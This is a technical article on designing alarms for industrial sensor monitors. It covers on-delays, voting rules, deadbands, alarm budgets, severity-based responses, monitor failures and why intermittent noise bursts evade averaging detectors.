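An on-delay holds back the alarm until the statistic has stayed beyond its threshold for a set time. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of a standard for exchanging data between machines, gives the example of a motor that briefly draws a large current when it starts. This is normal, but a sustained large current is a problem, and with an on-delay only the sustained current triggers the alarm.

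With one reading a second, an alarm with an on-delay of three seconds requires three crossings in a row. If normal readings cross independently with probability $p$, a run of at least $k$ crossings begins at any given reading with probability $(1-p)p^k$. For $p = 0.01$ and $k = 3$, this gives $3{,}600 \times 0.99 \times 0.01^3 \approx 0.004$ alarms an hour, or about one every 12 days.

The cost is a longer detection delay. Let $q$ be the probability that a reading crosses after a departure has begun, and $W_k$ the mean number of readings until $k$ in a row have crossed. The readings first have to complete a run of $k-1$ and then cross once more, and if that last reading fails to cross, the count starts again. Therefore

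$$W_k = W_{k-1} + 1 + (1-q)\,W_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W_k = \frac{1-q^k}{(1-q)\,q^k}.$$

An on-delay restarts its count after any reading that doesn't cross the threshold, so it is slow when a departure makes only some readings cross. A rule that requires $k$ crossings among the last $n$ readings can tolerate some that don't cross. Adnan and colleagues call this kind of rule a generalized delay timer. The table compares four rules for independent readings. A lasting noise level of 0.4 °C makes about half the readings cross, and a bias of just under 0.4 °C makes nine in ten cross.

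| Alarm rule | False alarms per hour | Mean delay, half of readings cross | Mean delay, nine in ten cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing | 36 | 2 readings | 1.1 readings |
| Two in a row | 0.36 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Three in a row | 0.004 | 14 | 3.7 |
| Three of the last five | 0.02 | 7.3 | 3.3 |

Requiring three of five readings to cross the threshold, rather than three in a row, halves the delay under heavy noise but gives about six times as many false alarms. Raising the threshold for this voting rule from 0.258 to 0.278 °C removes the extra false alarms, and the delay under heavy noise is still less than 8 readings. Voting is therefore the better choice for noise. These delays assume that the departure lasts. A five-second burst can end before enough readings have crossed the threshold.

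The figure of 0.004 holds only if crossings are independent. Suppose that half of all crossings are immediately followed by another, which is roughly what happens when successive readings have a correlation of 0.9. The 36 crossings an hour then form 18 runs, and a quarter of these last for three readings or more. That makes 4.5 false alarms an hour, over 1,000 times as many as before. The plant would have to wait for 13 crossings in a row before raising an alarm to bring the rate back to about 0.004 an hour.

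Requiring several threshold crossings in a row helps even less when the statistic comes from overlapping windows. A noise estimate from the last 100 readings shares 99 of them with the estimate a second earlier, so after one crossing, the next estimate will probably cross too. Waiting for three consecutive crossings therefore adds two seconds of delay and hardly any protection against false alarms. The protection is real if the three crossings must come from separate windows, but collecting those takes five minutes.

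### Clearing, latching and grouping

An alarm also needs a rule for switching off. If the noise alarm switches on when the estimate rises above 0.17 °C and off when it falls below the same value, random error in the estimate will switch it on and off repeatedly whenever the true noise level is near 0.17 °C. A lower threshold for switching off prevents this. The gap between the two thresholds is called a deadband or hysteresis, and it should be a few times the random error of the estimate. For a window of 100 readings, that error is about 0.012 °C, so 0.14 °C is a reasonable threshold for switching off.

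A deadband delays the return to normal but not detection. If the noise settles at 0.15 °C, which the soft sensor tolerates, only about one in six separate windows gives an estimate below 0.14 °C, so the alarm stays on for about ten minutes on average.

An off-delay keeps the alarm on until the statistic has stayed below the threshold for a set time. On the reactor, the quiet periods between bursts last 95 seconds. If the detector catches every burst, an off-delay of two minutes turns 36 alarms an hour into one continuous alarm, which stays on for two extra minutes after the last burst. A plant's general settings may be too short to bridge these quiet periods. The University of Hawaii's *List of Standards and Technical Reports of Interest to IIAPS Project* includes a requirement that alarms return to normal within 60 seconds for temperature and 15 seconds for flow and pressure.

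Latching keeps an alarm on until someone resets it, even if the cause has gone. If a loose connector disturbs the thermometer at 3 a.m., the alarm is still on the screen when the maintenance team arrives. Kondaveeti, Izadi and colleagues (2011) note in *On the use of delay timers and latches for efficient alarm design* that latches are common in the process industry. Latches add no detection delay, but they must be reset manually, and a screen full of old latched alarms can hide a new one. The OPC Foundation describes a remedy for alarms that people acknowledge and then forget. If the condition is still active after a set period, the alarm returns to its unacknowledged state as if it had just occurred.

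These settings cover what ISA's *Applying alarm management* calls a basic alarm, which typically has a trigger value plus an on-delay, an off-delay or a deadband. Alarms with more logic, such as limits that change with the operating mode, count as enhanced or advanced. Most control systems can therefore handle part of an input monitor's alarm logic without new software. ISA (2024) notes that deadbands and delay times may be specific to each control system, and has a separate technical report on choosing them.

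Grouping alarms helps when one fault affects many channels at once. If 20 thermometers share a failing power supply, they can produce 20 alarms within seconds. According to the University of Hawaii list, more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes is more than an operator can manage. The software can instead show the first alarm immediately, without waiting for the group to fill up, and add later alarms from thermometers on the same power supply to it. It should still list every channel, because an unrelated fault may start in the same minute.

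A stricter form of grouping raises an alarm only if several signals change together. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who work on deployed models in banking, online retail and industry. Teams with extensive monitoring reported many false positives. One team got a much cleaner signal by reacting only when signals shifted together, such as the share of missing values and the distribution of predictions. This delays the alarm until the slower signal shifts, and it misses faults that appear in only one signal. For example, a plant that raises an alarm only when two of its three thermometers agree would miss a fault in any single thermometer.

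### Setting thresholds from an alarm budget

Engineers can start from the number of alarms that staff can handle and set the threshold to match, rather than choosing a threshold first and then counting false alarms. Operators also have to attend to every other alarm in the plant. In *Adaptive Design of Alarm Systems in Industrial Processes*, Asaadi, Aslanseefat and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where redundant and misleading information overwhelmed the operators.

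Suppose the operators accept one false alarm a day from the input monitor, which watches 20 channels with two detectors each. Each of the 40 detectors may then raise one false alarm in 40 days, or about 0.001 an hour. For independent readings and an alarm after three crossings in a row, the permitted crossing probability follows from

$$3{,}600\,p^3 \approx 0.00104, \qquad p \approx 0.0066.$$

With Gaussian noise of 0.1 °C, this corresponds to a threshold of 0.272 °C on either side of the expected reading. If a single crossing is enough to raise the alarm, $p$ has to be about 0.0000003 and the threshold 0.513 °C. Both rules use the same budget, but they are good at different things:

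| Bias of the thermometer | Mean delay, one crossing of 0.513 °C | Mean delay, three crossings of 0.272 °C in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 °C | 60 readings | 8.7 readings |
| 0.4 °C | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 °C | 1.2 | 3.0 |

An on-delay can make detection faster under a fixed false-alarm budget, because it allows a lower threshold. Only large departures take longer to detect. A plant can run a rule with the delay and a rule without it side by side, giving each half of the detector's false-alarm budget.

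These thresholds are only starting values because real readings are autocorrelated. Engineers should run the complete alarm logic, including delays and grouping, on held-out recordings of normal operation and count the alarms. Checking one detector that fires every 40 days would take years, but the 40 detectors together should raise about 30 alarms in a month, enough to estimate the total rate to within roughly 20%. Channels that the soft sensor depends on heavily should get a larger share of the alarm budget than those it barely uses.

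Engineers seldom have examples of future changes to tune on, so Jourdan (2024), in *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, suggests a simpler procedure in which they start with a significance level of 5% and lower it whenever regular false alarms appear. This eventually stops these alarms, but it doesn't show which faults the monitor now misses. Engineers can check this with a severity–error curve, since the detector must still fire at the severity where the model's error reaches the allowed limit.

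### Responses by severity

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) argue that most monitoring raises an alarm without defining the response. Their software chooses among seven actions, each with a cost in arbitrary units. The costs are 0 for doing nothing, 0.05 for requesting a true value, 0.2 for recalibrating the outputs, 0.3 for handing selected cases to a person, 1 for adapting the model to recent inputs, 1.5 for returning to an earlier model and 12 for retraining. After retraining or returning to an earlier model, the software has to wait before it may do so again.

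The software also checks a random sample of recent predictions against true values and calculates an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound exceeds 20%, it hands over to a person and schedules one of the expensive repairs. Lamaakal and colleagues tested this on medical images from a sequence of hospitals:

| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
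| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Chosen actions, no check against true values | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Chosen actions with the check | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The comparison depends on the invented costs, and all the tests used images. The check would also be slow for a soft sensor. Even if every sampled estimate is right, a plant needs 14 independent samples to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 20% of estimates are wrong, because $0.8^{14} \approx 0.04$. With one laboratory result every four hours, collecting them takes more than two days. The plant therefore has to base its immediate response on the inputs, and can use laboratory results later to confirm or cancel it.

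The reactor's responses could look like this:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| One reading crosses its threshold | Flag the estimate in the log, without an alarm |
| Estimated noise between 0.17 and 0.3 °C | Widen the stated uncertainty and alert the operator |
| Noise above 0.3 °C, or a reading frozen for more than 30 seconds | Switch to a backup thermometer or to a simpler model that does not need the temperature |
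| No trustworthy thermometer and no validated substitute model | Disconnect the soft sensor from automatic control and let the operator work from laboratory samples |
| The plant needs the estimate for protection and has no substitute | Bring the reactor to a safe state that engineers have defined in advance |

Mild responses can start earlier than severe ones because triggering them falsely does less harm. The software can flag an estimate 36 times an hour without disturbing anyone, but it should not switch thermometers that often. Each response therefore needs its own on-delay and clearing rule.

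The software can widen the displayed uncertainty only if someone has measured how the fault affects the model's error. On the invented severity–error curve, the soft sensor's error rises from 1.0 percentage point at a noise level of 0.2 °C to 1.34 at 0.3 °C, so the display can show the larger figure when noise reaches 0.3 °C. Nobody tested thermometer bias during validation, so the software has no basis for a number and should mark the estimate as unvalidated.

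A backup thermometer has to pass the same checks as the main one. Two good thermometers can differ by up to 0.4 °C, so an abrupt switch can cause a jump in the reading that neither the soft sensor nor the change detectors can distinguish from a process step. The software can move gradually from one reading to the other and should restart the detectors afterwards. A simpler model needs its own validation, with its own limits and allowed error.

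Disconnecting the soft sensor is not enough when a biased thermometer also gives wrong readings to the temperature controller, so the response has to cover the controller as well. Stopping the reactor can be dangerous if it leaves a reacting mixture without cooling, so process engineers have to choose the safe state beforehand.

### When the monitor itself fails

When a monitor raises no alarms, operators can't tell from the silence alone whether it has crashed or found nothing wrong. Mistaking a failed monitor for a normal reading can be costly. Siemens writes that the fire at the Buncefield oil depot, which followed a tank overflow and caused a loss of $1.6 billion, could have been prevented if the tank's level gauge or high-level switch had notified the operators.

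A crashed monitor can't report its own failure, so the receiving system has to check that the monitor is still running. The monitor needs to send its own heartbeat, with a time stamp and a counter, to confirm that the inputs are within limits. If the heartbeat stops for five seconds, for example, or the counter stops rising, the receiving system treats the inputs as unchecked.

Some failures leave the monitor running but unable to raise an alarm. In most programming languages, any comparison with an invalid number is false. If a missing reading makes the noise estimate invalid, the test "estimate greater than 0.17" is false and the alarm stays off. It is safer to accept the inputs only if the estimate is at most 0.17, so that an invalid number counts as a failure. An invalid number can also remain in a running sum such as CUSUM and permanently disable it. After a restart, the monitor should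 report "unknown" until its windows are full.

A plant can respond less severely to a failed monitor than to a bad input. The soft sensor was probably working just before the monitor failed, and stopping production after every software crash would give staff a reason to switch the monitor off. The plant might allow unmonitored operation for ten minutes, with a visible warning, and then hand over to the operator. If the estimate protects people or equipment, the plant may need to hand over immediately.

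### Repair, update or retrain

When an alarm persists, retraining the soft sensor is only one possible remedy. Jourdan interviewed 15 industrial practitioners, who repeatedly mentioned five causes of change: sensor and data-quality problems, seasonal patterns, new machine or product settings, network or hardware faults, and changes in materials. A faulty sensor should be repaired, because a model retrained on its readings would be wrong again after the repair.

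The practitioners usually fixed problems only after production had suffered. Tracing the cause can also take a long time. In one focus group held by Leest and colleagues, a team spent about two weeks finding a configuration change that had spread through several stages of its data processing. The system had recorded the version, but nobody had matched it with the time of the shift. A plant can avoid some of this work by recording maintenance, software updates, feedstock deliveries and grade changes on the same timeline as its alarms.

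| Cause of the alarm | Soft sensor's error on new laboratory samples | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty instrument or data path | Any | Repair it, keep the model and the reference data |
| Temporary disturbance | Any | Use a fallback until it ends |
| Lasting, legitimate process change | Within the allowed limit | Validate the new conditions and add them to the reference data |
| Lasting, legitimate process change | Above the allowed limit | Retrain, validate again and set new limits |
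| Unknown | Any | Keep the fallback and continue the investigation |

The engineers have to repeat the stress tests before they add new data to the reference data. A few good laboratory results show that the soft sensor works with the new feedstock at the present noise level, but not that it still tolerates noise of 0.2 °C. The engineers should also keep the old reference data and model in case the plant returns to its earlier state.

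Retraining is sometimes unavoidable. Jourdan describes models that use a milling machine's internal signals to predict whether a part will be within tolerance. Two batches of parts, one from the summer of 2020 and the other from the winter of 2022, were made with the same machine and experimental design. The average accuracy of eight models trained on the first batch fell from 94% to 52% on the second. About 79% of the later parts were good, so even the best model, at 72%, was less accurate than calling every part good. Jourdan attributes the decline to gradual wear, ageing and the change of season, changes that a machine operator would not notice.

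Before responding to a drift alarm, engineers should rule out a false one. A short run of correlated readings covers only part of the reference data, so it can look like drift even when nothing has changed. Jourdan's method takes the reference rows in the model's predicted class, finds those most similar to the recent rows, and compares the recent rows only with these. This raised the share of correct drift alarms in a milling experiment, but the method can miss changes in how often familiar states occur.

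### When adaptation learns a fault

Some monitors update their reference automatically. Suppose the reference value is an exponentially weighted average of past readings with a time constant $\tau$, and an instrument drifts at a constant rate $\beta$. The average follows the drift, and the difference between the two settles at

$$\beta\tau.$$

Suppose a coolant flow meter drifts by 0.1 m³/h a week, and the monitor raises an alarm when the reading is 0.5 m³/h from its reference. If the reference is fixed, the alarm comes after five weeks. If the reference follows the readings with a time constant of one day, the gap between them never exceeds about 0.014 m³/h. After a year the meter is wrong by more than 5 m³/h, and the monitor has raised no alarm.

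Jourdan reports a factory system that accepts this risk by design. A chemical company sieves pigment through a fine vibrating mesh that occasionally tears and lets oversized particles into the product. Workers check the mesh through a window every two hours, but dust often hides the damage. Vibration sensors can detect a tear, but normal vibration also changes with each batch because workers refit the mesh and the pigment differs. A torn mesh stays torn, so a lasting change in vibration could be either a tear or harmless drift.

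The software therefore trains a new autoencoder on the first two hours of every production run. In four trials with artificial tears, the best version had an average AUROC of 0.91. After the company installed the system on two machines in late 2023, two tears occurred, and a later check confirmed that the software had detected both. Two events are too few to estimate how many tears it will miss. The software also cannot detect a tear that starts during the two hours of training, because it then learns to treat the torn mesh as normal. Inspecting the mesh at the end of those two hours would catch most of these tears.

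Asaadi and colleagues put a limit on adaptation in their 2024 design for alarm thresholds. They first use historical data to find the threshold that best separates normal from faulty values. In operation, the software takes the last 200 readings, moves forward by 65 at a time and computes the KS distance from normal historical data. The result falls into one of three ranges:

- Up to 0.20, the data count as similar and the alarm threshold stays as it is.
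- Between 0.20 and 0.45, the software assumes a legitimate shift and recalculates the threshold from the recent readings and old faulty data.
- Above 0.45, it assumes a fault.

The historical data stay fixed, so a slow drift cannot move the limit of 0.45. But the size of a change does not reliably indicate its cause. If the readings are Gaussian, the middle range corresponds to a shift of 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. Readings from a drifting instrument pass through this range first, and the alarm threshold moves with them. A legitimate change of feedstock that shifts the readings by 1.5 standard deviations is above this range and counts as a fault.

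The published test covers one variable, the flow into a tank, and 4,000 readings from before the fault began. It shows that the threshold can follow normal changes, but not that it still detects a fault after adapting. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that operators can disregard an alarm if the variable is in its normal range according to the adapted threshold. This would be unsafe for an input monitor, because nobody has tested the soft sensor in the new range. The monitor can display the adapted threshold beside the original alarm as extra information.

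Automatic updates should have a limit on the total change they make after validation, as Tveten and Stakkeland suggested for the ship motors. The software can also prepare a new reference but not use it until an engineer approves it.

### Telling legitimate change from failure

Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues tried to give the person who makes this decision better evidence in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2024). They used 10,000 simulated samples from a steel mill that rolls strip thinner. The first 8,000 came from one common product. The rest came in four groups of 500, which covered, in order, a rare product, a bearing failure while the mill was rolling that rare product, and two more rare products. Four standard anomaly detectors, trained on the common product, tended to flag the new products as well as the failure.

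Their own method has three steps:

1. A change detector compares motor currents and torques with earlier data. It found all four changes, 10 to 50 samples late.
2. Software adapts an anomaly classifier to the new data in batches of 50.
3. For each batch, the software calculates SHAP values, which measure how much each sensor contributed to the classifier's decisions, and plots them for an expert.

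The contributions of current and torque at the damaged rolling stand changed clearly when the classifier adapted to the failure, but much less when it adapted to the new products. An automatic detector applied to the same values also flagged torque at two healthy stands, probably false alarms, so a person makes the final decision. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues warn that without this decision, the classifier could adapt to a failure as if it were a new product.

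The evidence is thin because it comes from one simulated failure, and an expert had said in advance which signals mattered. The method also needs labels that mark individual samples as normal or anomalous. In the test data, 77% of the samples during the failure were labelled anomalous, compared with 6% to 13% for the products, so counting the labels could have revealed the failure.

The production schedule would have been a simpler clue. Three of the four changes coincided with the switch to a new product, while the failure began partway through a product's run. A monitor with access to the schedule can flag unscheduled changes and compare scheduled ones with reference data for the new product. A failure that starts during a changeover is harder to recognise, especially if the plant has not made the product before and has no reference data for it.

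## Why intermittent noise escapes monitors, and how to catch it

Intermittent noise often starts in the wiring or its surroundings, not in the sensing element. A loose terminal makes and breaks contact when a nearby pump vibrates or the cabinet warms up. A motor or a frequency converter induces voltages in a neighbouring signal cable each time it switches. A wireless sensor loses its link while a crane stands between it and the receiver.

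Radio loss usually removes readings instead of making them noisier, because a digital receiver discards damaged messages. If software then repeats the last value, the differences between successive readings are zero and the estimated noise level falls. Counting gaps per hour detects this fault better than any noise statistic.

*Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2020) describes an intermittent fault as one that lasts for a limited time and often recurs from the same cause. Such faults tend to get worse and may become permanent, so detecting them early can prevent a breakdown. A companion paper, *Detection of Intermittent Faults Based on an Optimally Weighted Moving Average* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2020), lists cases that other researchers have studied, including electrical interference in the sensor network of a smart home, poor contacts in the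 speed sensors of high-speed trains, voltage sags in rooftop solar systems, and faults in a gyroscope and a cement kiln.

### How averaging hides a burst

In the running example, the thermometer's noise level is 0.4 °C for five readings in every 100 and 0.1 °C for the rest. Variances average, so over a long window the noise level is

$$\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.1^2 + 0.05 \times 0.4^2} \approx 0.132 \text{ °C}.$$

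This long-run noise level is well below the validated 0.2 °C, although the noise inside each burst is twice the validated level. Bursts of this strength would raise the long-run level to 0.2 °C only if they filled a fifth of the time. At a duty cycle of 5%, the noise inside the bursts would have to reach 0.78 °C to do the same.

Distances between distributions have the same weakness. Let $F_0$ be the distribution of normal readings, $F_1$ that of readings inside a burst and $p$ the duty cycle. A long window contains a mixture of the two:

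$$F_{\text{new}} = (1-p)F_0 + pF_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F_{\text{new}} - F_0 = p\,(F_1 - F_0).$$

The gap between the curves shrinks by the factor $p$ at every point, and so do the KS and Wasserstein distances. MMD² shrinks by $p^2$, which is 1/400 here.

| Distance from normal readings | Burst readings alone | Whole window |
|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.29 | 0.015 |
| Wasserstein | 0.24 °C | 0.012 °C |

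For 300 independent readings and a large reference set, the KS threshold at the 5% level is 0.08, more than five times the diluted distance. Lowering the threshold to 0.015 would take about 8,700 readings, or nearly two and a half hours of data. The Wasserstein distance does somewhat better because it gives weight to extreme values. An unchanged window of 300 readings lies about 0.007 °C from the reference data by chance, so a distance of 0.012 °C is at least above average. But a harmless temperature rise of 0.012 °C would give the same distance.

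Shorter windows dilute the burst less. A window of $W$ readings that contains one whole burst, where $W$ is between 5 and 100, has a noise level of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01\,(W-5) + 0.16 \times 5}{W}}.$$

This equals 0.2 °C at $W = 25$, so only windows shorter than 25 readings show a noise level above the validated limit. The validation example used a window of 100 readings and an alarm limit of 0.17 °C. Random variation still pushes the estimate from such a window above that limit about 3% of the time.

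### Why other detectors miss bursts

The robust noise estimate is even less sensitive to bursts than the ordinary one. Klymenko's version fires only when the median of 40 successive differences is at least 1.8 times normal. A burst of five readings affects six differences, four inside it and one at each end. Even if all six were enormous, the median would rise only about 22% above normal, because it would still fall among the other 34 differences. With noise at four times the normal level, a burst has to last about 20 readings before the median typically reaches the threshold.

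The same software's outlier check might still catch the burst, since about three-quarters of the bursts in the example contain at least one reading beyond the threshold of 4.5 times the noise level. If it confirms the outliers, the software attributes them to the data path. It reports noise growth only if the noise is still high 40 readings after the first trigger, well after this burst has ended. A technician might therefore inspect the network when the fault is a loose terminal.

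A CUSUM for the variance does much better, detecting about four bursts in five. As before, $z_t$ is the deviation from the expected reading divided by the normal noise level of 0.1 °C. The chart tuned to a doubling of the noise adds $z_t^2 - 1.85$ to its sum at each reading. Inside a burst, $z_t^2$ averages 16, so five readings add about 71 on average, well above the limit of 28.

Bursts at 0.25 °C also exceed the validated limit, but they add only about 22 to the chart's sum, so the chart misses roughly two-thirds of them. The sum can fall by 81 during the 95 quiet readings that follow, so a missed burst does not help detect the next one. The chart accumulates evidence from burst to burst only if the long-run variance is more than 1.85 times normal, and even the strong bursts raise it to only 1.75 times.

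Delay rules depend on how many readings in a burst cross the threshold. With a threshold of 0.258 °C, 2.58 times the normal noise level, about 52% of burst readings cross. Three crossings in a row occur in about 28% of bursts, and three crossings among five readings in about 54%. With an on-delay of ten seconds, a five-second burst cannot normally raise an alarm, however strong it is. The minimum event duration that Klymenko proposes for each channel to reduce false alarms would also block an alarm if it were longer than the burst.

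Because bursts recur, even the rule that requires three crossings in a row should catch one within a few minutes, but the alarm clears within seconds. By the time an operator opens the trend display, the thermometer seems to be working normally, and the alarm looks like the many nuisance alarms that operators learn to ignore. Klymenko's software suppresses repeated reports of the same evidence for 40 readings after each decision, but the quiet periods here last 95 readings, so it counts every detected burst as a new event.

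### Bursts lost in storage or absorbed into the reference data

Many plants store fewer readings than their instruments produce. Suppose the plant's database keeps one reading a minute. If the bursts recur exactly every 100 seconds, the stored readings always fall at the same five points of the cycle, 20 seconds apart, and the chance that none of them ever falls inside a burst is 75%. Less regular bursts would affect about one stored reading in 20, and the affected readings would look like unrelated outliers.

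Storing one-minute averages is no better. A burst raises the random error of the average from 0.013 to 0.019 °C, which is invisible if the reactor's true temperature varies by 0.3 °C. Storing the minimum and maximum for each minute preserves much more evidence of the burst and takes little extra storage. The monitor itself should run on the full-rate data.

Mendoza, Puertas and colleagues, in *Development of a Residual-Based Anomaly Detection System with Persistence Logic*, monitor two diesel generators on a Colombian Navy training ship using even sparser data, which the crew write down by hand every hour. An EWMA smooths the differences between measured and predicted values, and the software declares an event only if the deviation persists. Mendoza and colleagues state that they do not aim to detect transients shorter than an hour. If one of their gauges had the same bursts as the reactor,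 about one hourly reading a day would fall inside a burst, and the persistence rule would usually discard it.

Bursts in the calibration data raise an outlier threshold much more than they raise the average noise. If engineers set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the deviations in a normal recording, it is 0.33 °C with clean data but about 0.93 °C if the recording already contains the bursts. Only 2% of later burst readings will cross the higher threshold. The recording's standard deviation rises by only a third, so the bursts are easy to miss in a quick check of the summary statistics. Klymenko's method, which calibrates its thresholds on 300 live readings, could end up with an outlier threshold of about ten times the noise level instead of 4.5.

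Before accepting a recording as reference data, engineers should compute the noise level in short windows and compare the largest values with the median. In Gaussian noise of 0.1 °C, about one five-reading window in a million has a noise level above 0.268 °C. If dozens of windows in a day's recording exceed that level, the recording probably contains bursts or heavy-tailed noise, and engineers should inspect the raw readings.

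### Guaranteed detectability

The theory by Zhao and colleagues concerns a fault that shifts the readings by a fixed amount while it is active. It uses a moving-average version of Hotelling's $T^2$. The monitor averages the last $W$ rows of readings and measures how far this average lies from the reference mean, taking account of the correlations between channels:

$$T^2 = (\bar x_W - \bar x_{\text{ref}})^\top S^{-1} (\bar x_W - \bar x_{\text{ref}}),$$

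where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the reference data. The averages vary less as $W$ grows, so the alarm limit can be tighter.

The active duration $\tau$ is the number of readings the fault lasts, and the inactive duration is the number until it returns. Zhao and colleagues call a fault guaranteed detectable if the alarm is certain to switch on before the fault ends and off before the next one begins. The guarantee holds only if the normal fluctuations alone would not have crossed the limit.

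The argument is simple for one channel with plenty of reference data. Let $\sigma$ be the noise level and $\delta$ the limit for a single reading in units of $\sigma$. The limit for an average of $W$ readings is $\delta\sigma/\sqrt W$. A shift of size $f$ that fills the window moves the average by $f$. In the worst case, the normal fluctuation lies right at the opposite limit, so an alarm is certain only if

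$$f > \frac{2\delta\sigma}{\sqrt W} \qquad (W \le \tau).$$

If the window is longer than the fault, the average moves by only $f\tau/W$, and the condition becomes

$$f > \frac{2\delta\sigma\sqrt W}{\tau} \qquad (W > \tau).$$

A longer window lowers the first bound but raises the second. For a fault that lasts five readings on the reactor's thermometer, with $\delta = 2.58$, the smallest detectable shifts are:

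| Window (readings) | Smallest shift certain to raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 °C |
| 3 | 0.30 °C |
| 5 | 0.23 °C |
| 10 | 0.33 °C |
| 20 | 0.46 °C |
| 50 | 0.73 °C |

A window detects an intermittent fault best when it is as long as the fault. A permanent fault has no best window length, because a longer window can always detect a smaller shift. For intermittent faults, the alarm also clears in time only if the window is no longer than the quiet period. The best window length is therefore the shortest of three durations: the quiet period before the fault, the fault itself and the quiet period after it.

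Engineers who know the size of the fault but not its duration should use the shortest window that meets the first condition, a length of more than $4\delta^2\sigma^2/f^2$ readings. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other window can guarantee detection where this one fails, and none gives a shorter delay. For a shift of 0.4 °C, this window is two readings long.

Requiring the alarm to clear between bursts is useful for a maintenance team that wants to time each burst, but it matters less for an input monitor. With 95 quiet readings between bursts, a window of 100 readings always contains some from a burst, so an alarm that stays on throughout would be correct.

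A fault that lasts fewer readings than the required window is not guaranteed to be detectable, and slower sampling reduces the number of readings per fault. Zhao and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that sets the sampling interval to a tenth of the process's time constant, and suggest shortening the interval if intermittent faults would otherwise be missed. For a reactor with a time constant of one minute, the rule gives a reading every six seconds, so a five-second burst contains at most one reading.

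A monitor with guaranteed detection can still raise false alarms. At Zhao and colleagues' significance level of 1%, normal fluctuations alone cross the limit in one reading out of 100, which is 36 times an hour at one reading a second. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in a million raises $\delta$ to 4.89 and the smallest detectable shift in a five-reading window from 0.23 to 0.44 °C.

### Using several window lengths

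Zhao and colleagues run several windows at once, from the shortest that can guarantee detection to the optimal length for the fault's duration. They treat the process as faulty as soon as any window raises an alarm. More windows also produce more false alarms, so the software checks each alarm after it ends. A real fault must keep an alarm on for a minimum time, derived from the theory, and the alarms from different windows must overlap. The software removes alarms that fail either test and similarly closes short gaps in real ones. This cleans up the record of past faults but comes too late for decisions the plant must make during the burst. The method also needs lower bounds on fault size and duration.

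The method was tested on two simulations. The first had two correlated variables and seven faults. The second was a stirred-tank reactor with one set of readings every 30 seconds and six faults in a flow sensor. Windows of one or two readings missed many of the faulty readings and raised many false alarms. Combining windows of 7 to 10 readings in the first test and 5 to 10 in the second located the start and end of every fault within a range of at most seven readings.

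The theory assumed faults of at least ten readings, but those in the tests lasted between 16 and 28 readings. In the simulated reactor, even the shortest lasted more than ten minutes. The results support the theory for small, fairly long shifts but provide little evidence about five-second bursts.

The method also assumes that readings are independent, but detecting short faults requires fast sampling, which makes successive readings more strongly correlated. In the companion paper, Zhao and colleagues therefore choose a separate weight for each reading in the window. They prove that equal weights are best for independent data and that the best weights for correlated data are symmetrical about the middle of the window.

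A single channel shows where such weights come from. If the correlation between readings is 0.5 at lag one and halves with each further reading, a weighted average of five readings varies least when the weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1 : 1 : 2. The middle readings get less weight because their neighbours carry much of the same information. This reduces the standard deviation of the average by only about 2%, so equal weights are good enough for one thermometer. Zhao and colleagues report better detection than several standard methods on simulated multichannel data, where the weights can also use the correlations between channels.

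Neither paper's fault model describes the noisy thermometer. Zero-mean noise doesn't change the expected average, so a monitor has to average a measure of deviation size instead, such as $z_t^2$, whose mean rises from 1 to 16 during a burst. The guarantee no longer holds, because any reading in a burst can fall close to its expected value by chance, but the trade-off between short and long windows remains.

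### What later tests cover

Recent work has not settled how to treat short bursts. In *Adaptive multi-scale threshold with time-gated evaluation for real-time Fault detection*, Aldrini and Chihi (2026) point out that control charts based on averages often miss transient faults. They combine an EWMA, which tracks slow changes, with the peak-to-peak range in a shorter window whose length adapts to the signal. On a laboratory conveyor that sorts parts, they report detection rates above 98% and no false alarms.

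The conveyor-monitoring software raises an alarm only if a deviation lasts, so that short transients do not disturb the operator. It also reduces each working cycle of the conveyor's motors to 100 evenly spaced points, so a burst in a long cycle could fall between two of them. The method is designed for faults that persist within a cycle. To reveal intermittent noise, it would have to keep a separate record of the transients it rejects.

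Published fault tests mostly use very short or very long disturbances. Klymenko's benchmark includes single spikes and long periods of raised noise, but also runs of three substituted values. The substituted values differ from the true ones by 6 to 15 times the noise level, so they are far easier to detect than most readings in the reactor's bursts.

SensorFault-Bench does not score models on short stretches of noise. In their appendix, Windmann and colleagues define bursts of lost data, but they use these only to train models. At the strongest setting, a burst continues from one reading to the next with probability 0.9, so it lasts ten readings on average. The bursts repeat an old value and add no noise.

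Some tests have used intermediate durations, however. The same appendix describes a 2010 study by Sharma and colleagues, who added noise to real sensor recordings for periods from under 15 minutes to over six hours. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1.5 or 3 times that of the local signal. These tests do not cover noise that lasts seconds and comes back repeatedly.

### When a burst harms the model

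A noise burst above the validated level can still leave the soft sensor's estimate acceptable. In the invented validation example, constant noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives an error of $\sqrt{0.6^2 + (4\sigma)^2}$ percentage points, and the allowed maximum is 1.0. If the soft sensor responds to an equally weighted average of its most recent readings, $\sigma^2$ in the formula becomes the average noise variance of those readings, and the error is largest when they include as much of the burst as possible. The table compares soft sensors that respond equally to constant noise but average different numbers of readings.

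| Readings averaged | Highest noise level over these readings | Highest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 °C | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.29 °C | 1.31 |
| 25 | 0.20 °C | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.15 °C | 0.85 |

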